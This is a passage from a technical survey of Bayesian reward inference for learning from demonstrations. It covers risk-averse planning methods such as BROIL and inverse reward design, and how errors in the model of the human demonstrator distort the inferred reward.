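$$\lambda\cdot\text{mean}+(1-\lambda)\cdot\text{CVaR}$$

where λ = 1 gives the usual policy for the mean reward and λ = 0 considers only the worst cases. In the example, A scores 4λ − 50(1 − λ) and B always scores 3, so A wins only if λ exceeds 53/54, or about 0.98. A learner with λ = 0.9 might seem nearly indifferent to risk, but it would choose B. The threshold also depends on how much of the tail counts. Over the worst 20%, A's CVaR is −20, and A wins once λ exceeds 0.96.

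A more extreme kind of caution plans for the worst possible reward, however unlikely. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how badly this can go. They gave a learner one demonstration of collision-free driving and asked it to rank three policies by an upper bound on how much value each might lose:

| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound | Bound on VaR |
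|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars and prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road but ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road and tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound assumes a reward that penalises whatever differs most from the demonstration. Because the demonstrator changed lanes at random, the largest difference was the safest policy's tendency to stay in the right lane, so the bound ranked that policy last. The value-at-risk (VaR) bound uses only rewards that fit the demonstrated actions, and it ranked the policies correctly.

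### BROIL as a linear programme

BROIL can find the best policy efficiently because a policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards. The weight $u(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, so the return under a sampled reward $R_i$ is $R_i\cdot u$.

CVaR is less obviously linear, but over the worst fraction $q$ of $N$ samples it equals

$$\max_\sigma\Big(\sigma-\frac{1}{qN}\sum_i\max(0,\;\sigma-R_i\cdot u)\Big)$$

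For policy A with $q$ = 0.1, try σ = 10. Only one of the ten samples falls short of 10, by 60, so the formula gives 10 − 60 = −50, as in the table. To remove the inner maximum, BROIL adds a variable $z_i$ for each sample and solves

$$\max_{u,\sigma,z}\;\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_i R_i\cdot u+(1-\lambda)\Big(\sigma-\frac{1}{qN}\sum_i z_i\Big)$$

subject to $z_i\ge\sigma-R_i\cdot u$, $z_i\ge0$, $u\ge0$ and, for every state,

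$$\sum_a u(s,a)=p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}p(s\mid s',a')\,u(s',a')$$

where $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states. The last condition makes the visits to a state match the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere, so that some policy could actually produce these frequencies. The policy then takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $u(s,a)/\sum_{a'}u(s,a')$. On a grid with 3,600 states, Brown and colleagues solved the programme in about two minutes on a laptop, not counting the time to compute the posterior.

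The best policy may be random. Suppose one route returns 10 under reward X and −10 under reward Y, another route does the opposite, and X and Y are equally likely. Either route alone has a CVaR of −10 over the worst half, but choosing between them by coin toss gives an expected return of 0 under both rewards. An agent that tosses the coin before each trip will average close to 0 over many trips. On a single trip it still loses 10 half the time, because BROIL guards against uncertainty about the reward, not against randomness in individual outcomes.

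### What BROIL does in its two test problems

The first test uses a prior over rewards and no demonstrations. A factory can replace a machine's parts or leave them alone as the machine ages through four states. Leaving them alone costs little on average, but the cost distribution has a tail that grows with age. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 rewards from the prior and measured the tail over the worst 1%. The factory never replaced parts with λ = 1, but with λ = 0 it always replaced them in the oldest state and sometimes in the two states before it. Intermediate values of λ greatly improved the tail with only a small loss in average return.

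In the second test, the learner sees one demonstration on a grid of white and red cells. The demonstrator walks to the exit over white cells, which suggests that red is worse but doesn't show by how much. The learner must then choose a route from a corner that the demonstration didn't cover, where the shortest path to the exit crosses red cells.

Even with λ = 0, the policy with the best CVaR takes a short cut through a red cell. In the worst samples white cells also carry a large penalty, so leaving quickly matters more than avoiding red. A second version of BROIL measures regret against the demonstrator, replacing each return with the policy's return minus the demonstrator's under the same reward. The worst samples are now those in which red is penalised much more than white, because a policy that enters red would do worse than the demonstrator in those samples. With λ = 0, this version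 avoids red altogether.

Both versions did better than maximum entropy IRL and an earlier worst-case method. However, Brown and colleagues scored all the policies on the same posterior samples BROIL used for optimisation, with no true reward to check against, so this comparison shows little about real performance.

### Continuous tasks

The linear programme needs a finite list of states and known transition probabilities. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, removed both requirements with PG-BROIL, which improves a policy by trial and error:

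1. Run the current policy and record what happens.
2. Compute its average return under each sampled reward.
3. Find σ, the value at risk, from these returns.
4. Make actions more likely if they look good under a weighted sum of the sampled rewards. Each reward gets a weight of λ, plus (1 − λ)/$q$ if the policy's return under it is σ or less.

With λ = 0.5 and $q$ = 0.1, a reward in the tail gets a weight of 5.5 and any other reward gets 0.5. Training therefore concentrates on the rewards under which the policy currently does badly. This needs no more experience than ordinary training, because the same recordings can be used for every reward.

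Javed and colleagues compared this with optimising the mean reward from Bayesian REX, using the same kind of posterior over rewards. One simulated robot had to pick up trash while staying out of a grey border, and learned from three pairs of ranked demonstrations. Another had to reach a target without any evidence about a region that sometimes lay in the way:

| Task | Measure | Mean reward | PG-BROIL |
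|---|---|---|---|
| Trash | Pieces collected | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| Trash | Steps in the grey border | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Reaching | Steps at the target | 94.5 | 102.0 |
| Reaching | Steps in the unknown region | 13.5 | 1.7 |

The cautious trash robot also collected far more trash. In the demonstrations, being in the white area was correlated with being preferred, so the mean reward gave it about as much weight as picking up trash, and a robot could earn reward just by staying there. Many of the sampled rewards gave the white area a negative weight, so a robot had to collect trash to do well under those too. In the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9 on average, while the best of five other methods scored 1.7.

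These results use the λ that worked best in each task, 0.8 for trash and 0.3 for boxing. A learner that doesn't know the true reward can't select λ this way. Values of λ near zero also made training unstable. In a navigation task, the policy for λ = 0 had a lower mean and CVaR than the one for λ = 0.2.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

The posterior in all this need not come from demonstrations. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, consider a designer who writes a reward function for a robot and tests it in some training environment. They treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. A designer whose true reward weights are $w$ writes the weights $\tilde w$ with probability

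$$P(\tilde w\mid w)\propto\exp(\beta\,w\cdot\tilde\phi)$$

where $\tilde\phi$ holds the expected feature totals of a robot that follows $\tilde w$ in the training environment. This is a Boltzmann model in which the "action" is writing a reward, and β measures how good the designer is at it.

Making the probabilities add up to 1 requires planning with every reward the designer could have written. One approximation avoids this by turning the problem back into IRL. The robot plans with the written reward in the training environment, treats the resulting behaviour as if it had been demonstrated β times, and runs maximum entropy IRL on those demonstrations.

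In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' main example, the designer has grass and dirt in mind and forgets about lava. The training map has no lava, so every possible weight on lava leads to the same behaviour there, and the posterior for that weight is the same as the prior. A robot that optimises the reward as written gets no penalty for lava and drives through it. A posterior alone would not prevent this. If the prior for lava's weight is centred on zero, the posterior mean is also zero, and a robot that plans with the mean drives through the lava too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot assume, at each step, the lowest reward that any posterior sample gives, which makes it go round the lava.

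The same approach worked when two sensors agreed during training but disagreed about new terrain. The robot went to the target that both sensors recognised. The approach also reduced encounters with lava when the robot had no lava feature, only 50 raw numbers for each cell. Results were worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as grass, dirt or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

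Taking the lowest reward at every step is stricter than taking the worst sample for the whole trip. Suppose that in one sample lava is worth −10 and ice 10, and in another the values are reversed. A trip across one of each totals 0 under both samples, but the step-by-step rule scores it −20. The stricter rule worked better in the experiments. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest this is because it only requires each terrain to have a low reward in some sample, while the other rule requires a single sample in which all of them have low rewards.

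The drawback of this caution is that the robot avoids everything new, even what they call "a giant pot of gold". They expected that the robot would have to ask the designer about such cases. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) extends their method in that direction.

### How much caution gained on 100 gridworlds

Bajgar and colleagues measured the effect of CVaR on the 100 random grids used to compare QVIRL with AVRIL. For each method, they found one policy that maximises the mean reward and another that maximises CVaR over the worst 10% of the method's own posterior. They evaluated both policies on samples from ValueWalk, the most accurate of the three methods. Scores are again scaled so that, under the true reward, a random policy gets 0 and the optimal policy gets 100. A policy can score higher under other rewards in the posterior, so averages can exceed 100.

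| Policy | True reward | Posterior average | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Optimal for the true reward | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

With ValueWalk, optimising CVaR improved the worst 10% by 2.2 points and lowered the average by 4.4. With QVIRL, it improved the worst 10% by 0.7 points and lowered the average by 16.8. Both improvements are smaller than the standard errors of the scores (2.3 to 3.9), although a paired comparison on the same grids would be more precise. The prior mean was −1, so the policy for the mean reward probably already avoided many unfamiliar cells, which left little for CVaR to improve.

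AVRIL had by far the least accurate posterior and gained the most from cautious planning. Its cautious policy did better in every column, so Bajgar and colleagues are not quite right that CVaR lowered the average return for all methods.

The policy that is really best, shown in the last row, has a lower CVaR than every policy from ValueWalk or QVIRL because it freely crosses cells that the demonstrations never covered. A low CVaR therefore means that the learner has little evidence that a policy is safe, not that the policy is bad.

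### Caution relies on the tail of the posterior

A cautious policy depends most on the part of the posterior that the learner estimates least accurately. In the factory test, the worst 1% consisted of only 20 sampled rewards. *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* (Ruan, Chen and Ho, 2023) tested how this affects decisions by giving a learner 1,000 reward samples for each of two actions, one of which was better by a fixed amount. When the distribution had fat tails, a learner using VaR picked the better action considerably more often than one using CVaR, which averages over the most extreme samples.

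Gaussian approximations have a different problem, which is that the CVaR over the worst 10% is always the mean minus 1.75 standard deviations, whatever the shape of the true tail. Policy A's return has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 18. A Gaussian with those values has a CVaR of about −28, but the correct value is −50. QVIRL's posteriors are Gaussian, and on a 3 × 3 grid Bajgar and colleagues found that many of the true reward posteriors had a longer tail on the low-reward side. They suggest that QVIRL's cautious policy fell behind ValueWalk's because its tails were inaccurate.

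A planner can also allow for errors in the posterior itself. Ruan and colleagues assume only that the true distribution of rewards is within some distance of the estimated one, and plan for the worst distribution in that range. For VaR, they prove that this is equivalent to using the estimated distribution with a stricter risk level, if that distribution is Gaussian or has a similar shape. For example, the planner might use the 5% tail instead of the 10% tail. Their model, which combines the mean with VaR, beat BROIL on both measures in their experiments, but the choice of measures favoured their model because BROIL optimises CVaR.

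*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a similar penalty for training language models on human feedback. For a Gaussian posterior, the cautious reward is

$$\text{mean}-\frac{\text{variance}}{2\kappa}$$

where κ is the strength of the usual penalty on moving away from the original model. With κ = 1, a response with a mean reward of 2 and a variance of 1 scores 1.5, less than one with a mean of 1.8 and a variance of 0.1, which scores 1.75. Training already requires a value for κ, so nobody has to choose a separate level of caution. For posteriors that aren't Gaussian, further terms can account for a longer tail on one side.

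A stricter level or a larger penalty helps if the posterior is too narrow, but neither protects against a danger missing from every sample. This can happen when Bayesian REX's network gives a harmless screen and a dangerous one the same features. Brown and colleagues state that BROIL does not guarantee safety.

### Are returns under different rewards comparable?

CVaR ranks the sampled rewards by how badly a policy does under each, which assumes that a return of 5 means the same under all of them. Behaviour doesn't fully justify this. Suppose two rewards are equally likely and the learner chooses between policies X and Y:

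| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Return under reward 1 | 10 | 8 |
| Return under reward 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Return under reward 2 plus a constant | 15 | 16 |

With the first two rows, the worst half gives 5 for X and 6 for Y, so the cautious choice is Y. Adding the constant changes these values to 10 and 8, so the cautious choice becomes X. In a never-ending task, no demonstration can reveal the constant, so the prior determines the choice. Comparing means avoids this problem because X's mean is half a point higher with or without the constant.

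Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that cautious planning needs a reference point. The best of the three they tried was the average behaviour that the written reward produces in training. BROIL's regret version uses the demonstrator's behaviour as the reference. Subtracting the reference's return from a plan's return cancels any constant added to the reward and the effect of any potential-based shaping.

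Differences in scale remain, and they affect the mean as well. Brown and Niekum point out that multiplying a reward by a positive number can make a policy's loss arbitrarily large without changing the optimal policy. They rescale the weights so that their absolute values sum to 1, which assumes that the demonstrator's preferences have the same total strength under every hypothesis. If β is known, the scale can be inferred from the demonstrator's mistakes instead. No such scale exists when the rewards represent different moral theories. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) warns that averaging gives undue weight to a theory that uses smaller units, and that some theories may have no common scale.

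The choice of reference also affects the decision. Measured against a demonstrator who follows Y, X is better by 2 under reward 1 and worse by 1 under reward 2, so a learner that looks only at the worst half stays with Y. If the demonstrator follows X, the same learner stays with X. The reference policy always scores zero against itself, so with λ = 0 the learner leaves it only for a policy that beats it on average in that policy's own worst cases. The demonstrator is therefore a sensible default reference only if they were competent.

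## What happens to the posterior when the demonstrator model is wrong

A cautious learner avoids actions that would be very bad under some plausible reward, so it needs a posterior that is wide enough. Bayes' rule gives the right width only if the true reward is drawn from the prior and the demonstrator behaves as the model assumes. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly with real people.

### What calibration tests check

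A learner is calibrated if its 90% credible intervals contain the true reward 90% of the time. Exact Bayesian inference has this property under the two conditions above. Suppose someone repeatedly draws a reward from the prior and then draws demonstrations from the model for that reward. Among the cases that produce the same demonstrations $D$, the true reward follows the posterior $p(R\mid D)$. An interval that holds 90% of the posterior therefore contains the true reward in 90% of those cases.

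If the model is correct, a 90% posterior interval contains the true reward 90% of the time on average over the prior, but its coverage can be much lower for a particular reward. Suppose the prior is a standard normal distribution and the learner gets one measurement of the reward with a standard error of 1. The 90% interval then contains the truth 98% of the time if the reward is 0, 63% if it is 2 and 25% if it is 3. The average is still 90% because rewards as large as 3 are rare under the prior.

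The 100 gridworlds on which Bajgar and colleagues compared QVIRL with AVRIL met both conditions by design. Such a test can expose a poor approximation of the posterior, as it did for AVRIL, but it can't show whether the intervals would be right for people, because QVIRL's results on it don't depend on whether people behave as the Boltzmann formula predicts.

### A wrong β

A learner that assumes too high a β becomes overconfident, as the first section's two candidate rewards, A and B, show. Under A, left is better than right by 1, and under B, right is better by 1. After one observed action, a learner that assumes β = 2 is 88% confident in the reward that favours that action. If the true β is 0.5, the demonstrator takes the better action only 62% of the time, so the favoured reward is the true one 62% of the time. Once one action has been taken four more times than the other, the learner's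 odds on the reward that favours it are about 3,000 to 1, when they should be 7.4 to 1.

The learner would still find the right reward eventually if these were the only two candidates, but it may not if there are more. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of two features, with weights of 0.6 and 0.8. To fix the reward's scale, the learner considers only positive weights whose squares add up to 1. It watches two kinds of choice equally often, one between options that differ by one unit of the first feature and the other between options that differ by one unit of the second.

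| True β | Assumed β | Best-fitting weights with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.40 and 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.63 and 0.78 |

The demonstrator would prefer three units of the first feature, worth 1.8, to two units of the second, worth 1.6. The learner that overestimates β would choose the two units of the second feature, and more data would only make it more certain. The learner that underestimates β by the same factor gets the weights almost right.

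The error in the first row disappears if the learner can also adjust the reward's scale. It then infers weights of 0.15 and 0.2, which are a quarter of the true weights and lead to the same choices. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes, for a close relative of the Boltzmann model, that this works only if the learner allows rewards of that size. The harm from a wrong β therefore depends partly on what the learner assumes about the reward's scale.

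Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested wrong values of β on 10 × 10 grids with tiles of four colours. They fixed the scale as in the example. One learner always assumed β = 1, another knew the true value, and a third estimated it from separate tasks. When the simulated demonstrator was very unreliable, assuming β = 1 led to much higher regret than estimating β, which worked about as well as knowing it. When the demonstrator was more reliable than the learner assumed, the wrong assumption hardly affected regret.

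Underestimating β made the inferred weights less accurate, probably because averaging widely spread weight vectors produces a short vector. This increases the error in the weights without necessarily changing the policy. A low β is therefore safer for choosing actions, but not for measuring what someone wants.

Ghosal and colleagues give two arguments for why overestimating β is worse than underestimating it. The first, which is sound, is that if the demonstrator picks an option worth 1 less than the best, the likelihood of the true reward is at most $e^{-\beta}$, which is 0.61 when β = 0.5 but 0.007 when β = 5. The second is a proposition that if the demonstrator always picks the best option, the true reward maximises the likelihood for any assumed β. This is false, because a reward under which the same option exceeds the others by a wider margin has a higher likelihood. The proof leaves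 out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, as Ramachandran and Amir's proof did.

QVIRL showed a similar asymmetry. Bajgar and colleagues picked four values of β, which produced behaviour ranging from random to optimal, and tested every combination of true and assumed values with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations and 30 random seeds. They compared the probabilities that the learner and the demonstrator gave to the best action. With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed a β below the true one. The correct value mattered more with more demonstrations, but slightly underestimating β was still better than overestimating it. The test measured predictions of behaviour, so it doesn't show how far a wrong β distorts the credible intervals.

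Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, tested a related parameter, β₀, which measures how reliably a person chooses the best type of feedback. If someone switches a robot off when she could have corrected its path, a learner can infer that no correction would have been good enough. But if she chose between the two at random, the learner has no basis for this inference. In simulations with 50 reward functions, assuming a positive β₀ when the true value was zero changed the posterior a lot and led to high regret. When the true value was 2.5 or more, a wrong β₀ changed the posterior very little.

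In these simulations the true β₀ did not always give the lowest regret. This may be partly because Jeon and colleagues averaged regret over policies for rewards drawn from the posterior, a measure that can favour overconfidence. In the example with rewards A and B, suppose the true β is 2 and the learner has seen one action. It chooses wrongly 21% of the time if it acts on a reward drawn from its correct posterior, but only 12% of the time if it is wrongly certain of the likelier reward.

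### Demonstrators who are still learning

Bayesian IRL usually assumes that the demonstrator's policy does not change. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) simulated demonstrators that were still learning the task. Each demonstrator starts with all its Q-value estimates at zero, chooses actions with the Boltzmann formula, and updates the estimates by Q-learning after each attempt. Its first actions are therefore random, whatever its reward function. An IRL algorithm that assumes a fixed policy will infer from them that the demonstrator has almost no preference about where it goes.

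The test used a slippery 5 × 5 grid with a hole and two reward cells. Each reward cell could be worth 0 to 4, which gave 25 possible reward functions, each with a 4% prior probability. Giles and Chan ran 150 simulations with β = 2. When the learner wrongly assumed that the demonstrator's policy was fixed, the posterior probability of the true reward was barely above 4% after 181 trajectories. The opposite mistake, assuming that an experienced demonstrator was still learning, was about as harmful.

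Wrong assumptions about the details of the learning process mattered much less. Giles and Chan varied a parameter between 0 and 1 that controls how far the demonstrator looks ahead when updating her estimates. When the true value was 0.5, the posterior probability of the true reward was at least 20% for every assumed value from 0 to 0.8.

The learner's inferences were worst for the earliest trajectories and improved as the demonstrator's behaviour became more consistent. This supports the common approach of letting people practise before recording them. Otherwise, early mistakes would keep distorting the posterior, because the likelihood is the product of the probabilities of all the trajectories.

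Discarding the practice runs also loses information, because a learner with the right model can infer things from them that it could never infer from expert behaviour. Suppose two buttons each give an apple or a banana with equal probability. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so her choices don't show which fruit she likes. A beginner who gets an apple and presses the same button again probably likes apples. Giles and Chan also tested four rewards that differed only by potential-based shaping, which a learner cannot tell apart by watching a demonstrator who has finished learning. With β = 5, the posterior probability of the true reward approached 1 when the demonstrator was still learning and the learner modelled this correctly.

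### Options the person did not have

The Boltzmann formula compares the chosen action with the alternatives, so the learner needs to know what those alternatives were. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, a 2020 paper by Freedman, Shah and Dragan, gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she didn't notice the cheaper ones. A robot that thinks she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging and high prices.

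A learner that is wrong about the demonstrator's options can even infer the opposite preference. Suppose a person who dislikes lava can take a path with 5 lava cells or one with 6, and she takes the first. With β = 1 and a reward of either −1 or +1 per lava cell, the correct odds are 2.7 to 1 that she dislikes lava. If the learner assumes her options were paths with 5, 2 and 1 lava cells, it infers odds of about 71 to 1 that she likes lava.

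Freedman and colleagues tested different errors on four 20 × 20 grids with lava, a goal and a reward or cost for each step. The simulated person always chose her best available path. They measured regret relative to a learner that knew her real options, so a negative number means that the wrong assumption happened to help. Each row is an average over 24 runs:

| Options the learner assumes | Best option available to the person? | Mean regret |
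|---|---|---|
| Some missing | Yes | 0.04 |
| Some extra | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing and some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Some extra | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing and some extra | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most of these mistakes didn't change the quality of the policy. The high average in the last row comes largely from a few very bad runs. The worst had a regret of 24.7 and alone accounts for half of that average. These errors are so harmful because the person's choice can be the worst of all the options the learner considers, as in the lava example.

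The first two rows are mirror images because Freedman and colleagues counted each pair of option sets in both directions. They prove that regret averages zero if each set is equally likely to be the real one and the person would choose the same option from either. In practice, the errors may mostly go one way, so the average may not be zero. In another test, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the learner also considered paths that avoided the lava by never reaching the goal. This small difference led to a regret of 0.67.

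Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. In the lava example, adding the path with 6 lava cells to the learner's list lowers the odds that the person likes lava from 71:1 to 20:1, but the learner still wrongly infers that she probably likes it.

### A reward that the learner cannot represent

A person may also care about something missing from every candidate reward. Suppose someone goes left six times out of ten because she is avoiding a dog that moves around, and the learner considers only rewards A and B. With β fixed at 2, the odds for A are 55 to 1. But a person with reward A and β = 2 would go left 88% of the time, and this person did so only 60% of the time. The best-fitting β is 0.41, which lowers the odds to 2.25 to 1.

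Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use this effect to detect missing features. Their robot arm carries a cup from a shelf to a table. It knows about three features, which are the efficiency of the movement, the cup's distance from the table and its distance from a laptop. The robot computes a joint posterior over the weights and β, with the length of the weight vector fixed at 1 so that values of β are comparable. They gave it three demonstrations:

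| Demonstration | Posterior over weights | Posterior over β |
|---|---|---|
| Computed path that keeps the cup near the table | Concentrated on the right weights | Highest value |
| Person's attempt to do the same | Peaks at the right weights, but less sharply | Moderately high |
| Computed path that keeps the cup away from the person | Spread almost evenly | Lowest values |

In the third case, the robot has no feature for the distance from the person, so no combination of weights explains the path. At β = 0 the path would be equally likely under every reward, and the posterior would equal the prior. A robot that finds only low values of β can therefore ignore the demonstration, or stop and ask what the person meant.

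However, a clumsy demonstrator can also produce a low β, and a high β doesn't prove that the features are complete. If the person always sits behind the laptop, a path that avoids her also avoids the laptop. The robot could then explain the path very well by the demonstrator's dislike of being near laptops, and do the wrong thing once she moved. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may mistake a missing feature for slight noise, especially when it has many candidate rewards to choose from. They expect the robot would need many more demonstrations to find a conflict that no candidate can explain.

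A good fit can also be uninformative about the reward. Ghosal and colleagues simulated very short-sighted demonstrators (γ = 0.1). The Boltzmann model fitted their behaviour well, but about equally well under all the sampled rewards, and this problem was not apparent from the fitted β.

### Wrong priors

A wrong prior does most damage where the data provide little information, while a wrong demonstrator model does most damage where they provide a lot. The earlier example with direct measurements of a reward makes this precise. The learner assumes a standard deviation of 1 both for the prior and for the measurement error. The table shows how often its 90% intervals contain the truth if one of these should really be 2:

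| Number of measurements | Prior too narrow | Measurement error too small |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 90% |
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 86% | 61% |
| 100 | 89% | 59% |

More data gradually corrects a wrong prior. If the assumed measurement error is too small, the estimate still improves with more data, but the interval around it becomes too narrow. A wrong β has a similar effect, but it can also shift the estimate, as it did with the weights of 0.40 and 0.92.

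Some changes to the reward, such as potential-based shaping, leave behaviour the same, so the learner has to rely on its prior to distinguish between these rewards, however many demonstrations it sees. If the prior is too narrow in these directions, the posterior's credible intervals stay too narrow. This matters mainly when the learner acts in a new environment.

Experiments rarely vary the prior on purpose. Choi and Kim's comparison of the posterior mean with the MAP estimate comes close, because they drew the true weights from a Gaussian but also ran the learner with a uniform prior. With the wrong prior, the posterior mean was about four times as far from the true weights in all four settings, but its policy lost more value in two settings and less in the other two. This is roughly what one would expect if much of the error lay in directions that hardly affect behaviour. However, the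 result doesn't show how the wrong prior affects the width of the intervals, and they tested the policies only in the training environment.

### Estimating β

Inferring β together with the reward helps when the demonstrator is less reliable than expected, but it requires an assumption that separates β from the reward's scale. Bobu and colleagues, for example, fix the length of the weight vector.

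The learner can instead measure β on a task where it already knows the reward. Ghosal and colleagues gave each simulated demonstrator four known rewards and collected five pieces of feedback per reward. The estimates of β were off by only about 0.05 on average.

Another experiment tested demonstrators with systematic biases, for which no value of β is exactly right. One kind of demonstrator was short-sighted and paid too much attention to the most intense moments. Assuming β = 1 gave a regret of 0.37, and estimating β lowered it to 0.11. A learner with a perfect model of both biases reached 0.05, but the standard errors of about 0.1 make this hard to distinguish from 0.11.

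Estimating β didn't help with demonstrators who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. The best-fitting β varied from one reward to another, so a value measured on one task didn't carry over to the next. When the bias was strong, no combination of β and reward fitted the behaviour well.

Seven people then gave demonstrations and compared pairs of paths on the same kind of grid. Ghosal and colleagues deliberately made demonstrations hard to give by having the agent move six times per second and keep sliding if the person didn't press a key. For each reward, they estimated β from the person's feedback on four other rewards. This improved the results for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons, which people found easy (p = 0.34). The improvement was clearest when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001), because β also affects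 which question seems most informative. The study had 35 trials, five per person, so these p-values are too small if the test treated all the trials as independent.

Measuring β this way requires people to pursue a made-up goal as they would their own, which Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge may be difficult outside the laboratory. The result also applies only to tasks of similar difficulty.

### Weakening the likelihood

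A learner that doesn't trust its model can give the data less weight by raising the likelihood to a power $c$ between 0 and 1:

$$p_c(R\mid D)\propto p(D\mid R)^c\,p(R)$$

With $c = 1/4$, four observed actions count as much as one. For rewards A and B, this has exactly the same effect as lowering β from 2 to 0.5, so it would fully correct the overconfidence in that example.

In the example with two features, raising the likelihood to a power would not correct the weights, because it doesn't change which reward fits best. The learner would still settle on weights of 0.40 and 0.92, but it would need four times as much data to become equally sure of them. Lowering β to its true value would correct the weights as well.

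If the demonstrator model is right, weakening the likelihood wastes most of the data. The best value of $c$ depends on how wrong the model is, which the learner usually doesn't know. The experiments with underestimated β give some support for weakening the likelihood, but they don't test it directly.

### Modelling particular mistakes

A more ambitious remedy is to model the demonstrator's mistakes explicitly. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) does this for people who overlook some features of a task while demonstrating it. The robot first collects ordinary demonstrations, then asks for more that focus on the features it learned little about from the first set. It uses a separate β for each feature in each set. In the second set, β is high for the features the robot asked about and low for the rest, so the robot infers little from how the person handled the other features.

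With only the first set, the learner could not distinguish whether someone ignored a feature because she didn't care about it or wasn't paying attention. The second set can separate the two explanations if people attend to what the robot asks about. The designer also has to choose the high and low values of β.

A more detailed model of the demonstrator can also make the inference worse if it describes a mistake the demonstrator doesn't make. In Giles and Chan's gridworld, treating an experienced demonstrator as a beginner left the posterior almost as uninformative as the prior. Jeon and colleagues found something similar with people who choose their type of feedback at random, and they recommend leaving the choice of feedback type out of the model if a person seems to be bad at choosing.

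## How much model error reward inference can tolerate

In the examples so far, some mistakes in the demonstrator model had little effect on the inferred reward, while others ruined the inference. No model of human behaviour is exact, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. Two groups of researchers have studied this mathematically, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

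### How a tiny model error can cause a large reward error

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies a learner that reports the single most likely reward instead of a posterior. It measures error in the model of the demonstrator by the KL divergence between the demonstrator's real action probabilities and the predicted ones, and error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred parameters and the true ones.

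Their first theorem shows that a small error in the model of the demonstrator can cause a large error in the inferred reward. It covers tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to turn a steering wheel. For any model, any dataset and any divergence above zero, there is a demonstrator who stays within that divergence of the model, but whose inferred reward is wrong by more than half the largest possible squared error. The actions in the dataset are also the ones this demonstrator is most likely to take.

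In one example, the demonstrator picks a number between 0 and 1. The reward depends on a parameter θ, with small numbers earning more if θ is near 0 and large numbers earning more if θ is near 1. The demonstrator follows the Boltzmann formula, except that when θ is below 0.001, she is about a billion times more likely than the formula predicts to pick a number in a tiny window next to 1. If the learner sees one such choice, it infers that θ is about 1, when θ is almost 0.

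If the window is 10⁻¹² wide, the divergence is only about 0.01, and the demonstrator picks a number in the window about 0.06% of the time. Numbers in the window count as her most likely choices only because the probability density is highest there. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this construction is adversarial and unlikely to arise in practice.

A posterior would also be wrong in this example, but less extreme. With a flat prior on θ, the single choice hardly changes the learner's beliefs, so values below 0.001 keep a probability of about 0.1%. A learner with the right model would favour those values by roughly 900,000 to 1.

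Model error affects the posterior through the probability the model assigns to the observed data. If the log-likelihood is off by at most $b$ for every candidate reward, the posterior odds between any two rewards are off by a factor of at most $e^{2b}$. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) proves more general results of this kind for errors in the likelihood or the prior. But errors can add up over a dataset. If the log-probability of each action is off by up to 0.01, $b$ can reach 10 after 1,000 actions.

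### A bound on the reward error

Hong and colleagues' second theorem is more encouraging:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\big]\le\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big]$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the true reward, $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred reward, $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator's policy, and $\tilde\pi$ is the policy the model predicts for the true reward. The theorem assumes strong log-concavity, meaning that the log-probability of every action, as a function of $\theta$, curves downwards by at least $c$ everywhere.

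With unlimited data, the reasoning is short:

1. The learner chooses the θ whose predictions have the smallest divergence from the demonstrator's behaviour.
2. The divergence at $\tilde\theta$ is therefore no larger than at $\theta^*$, where it equals the model's error.
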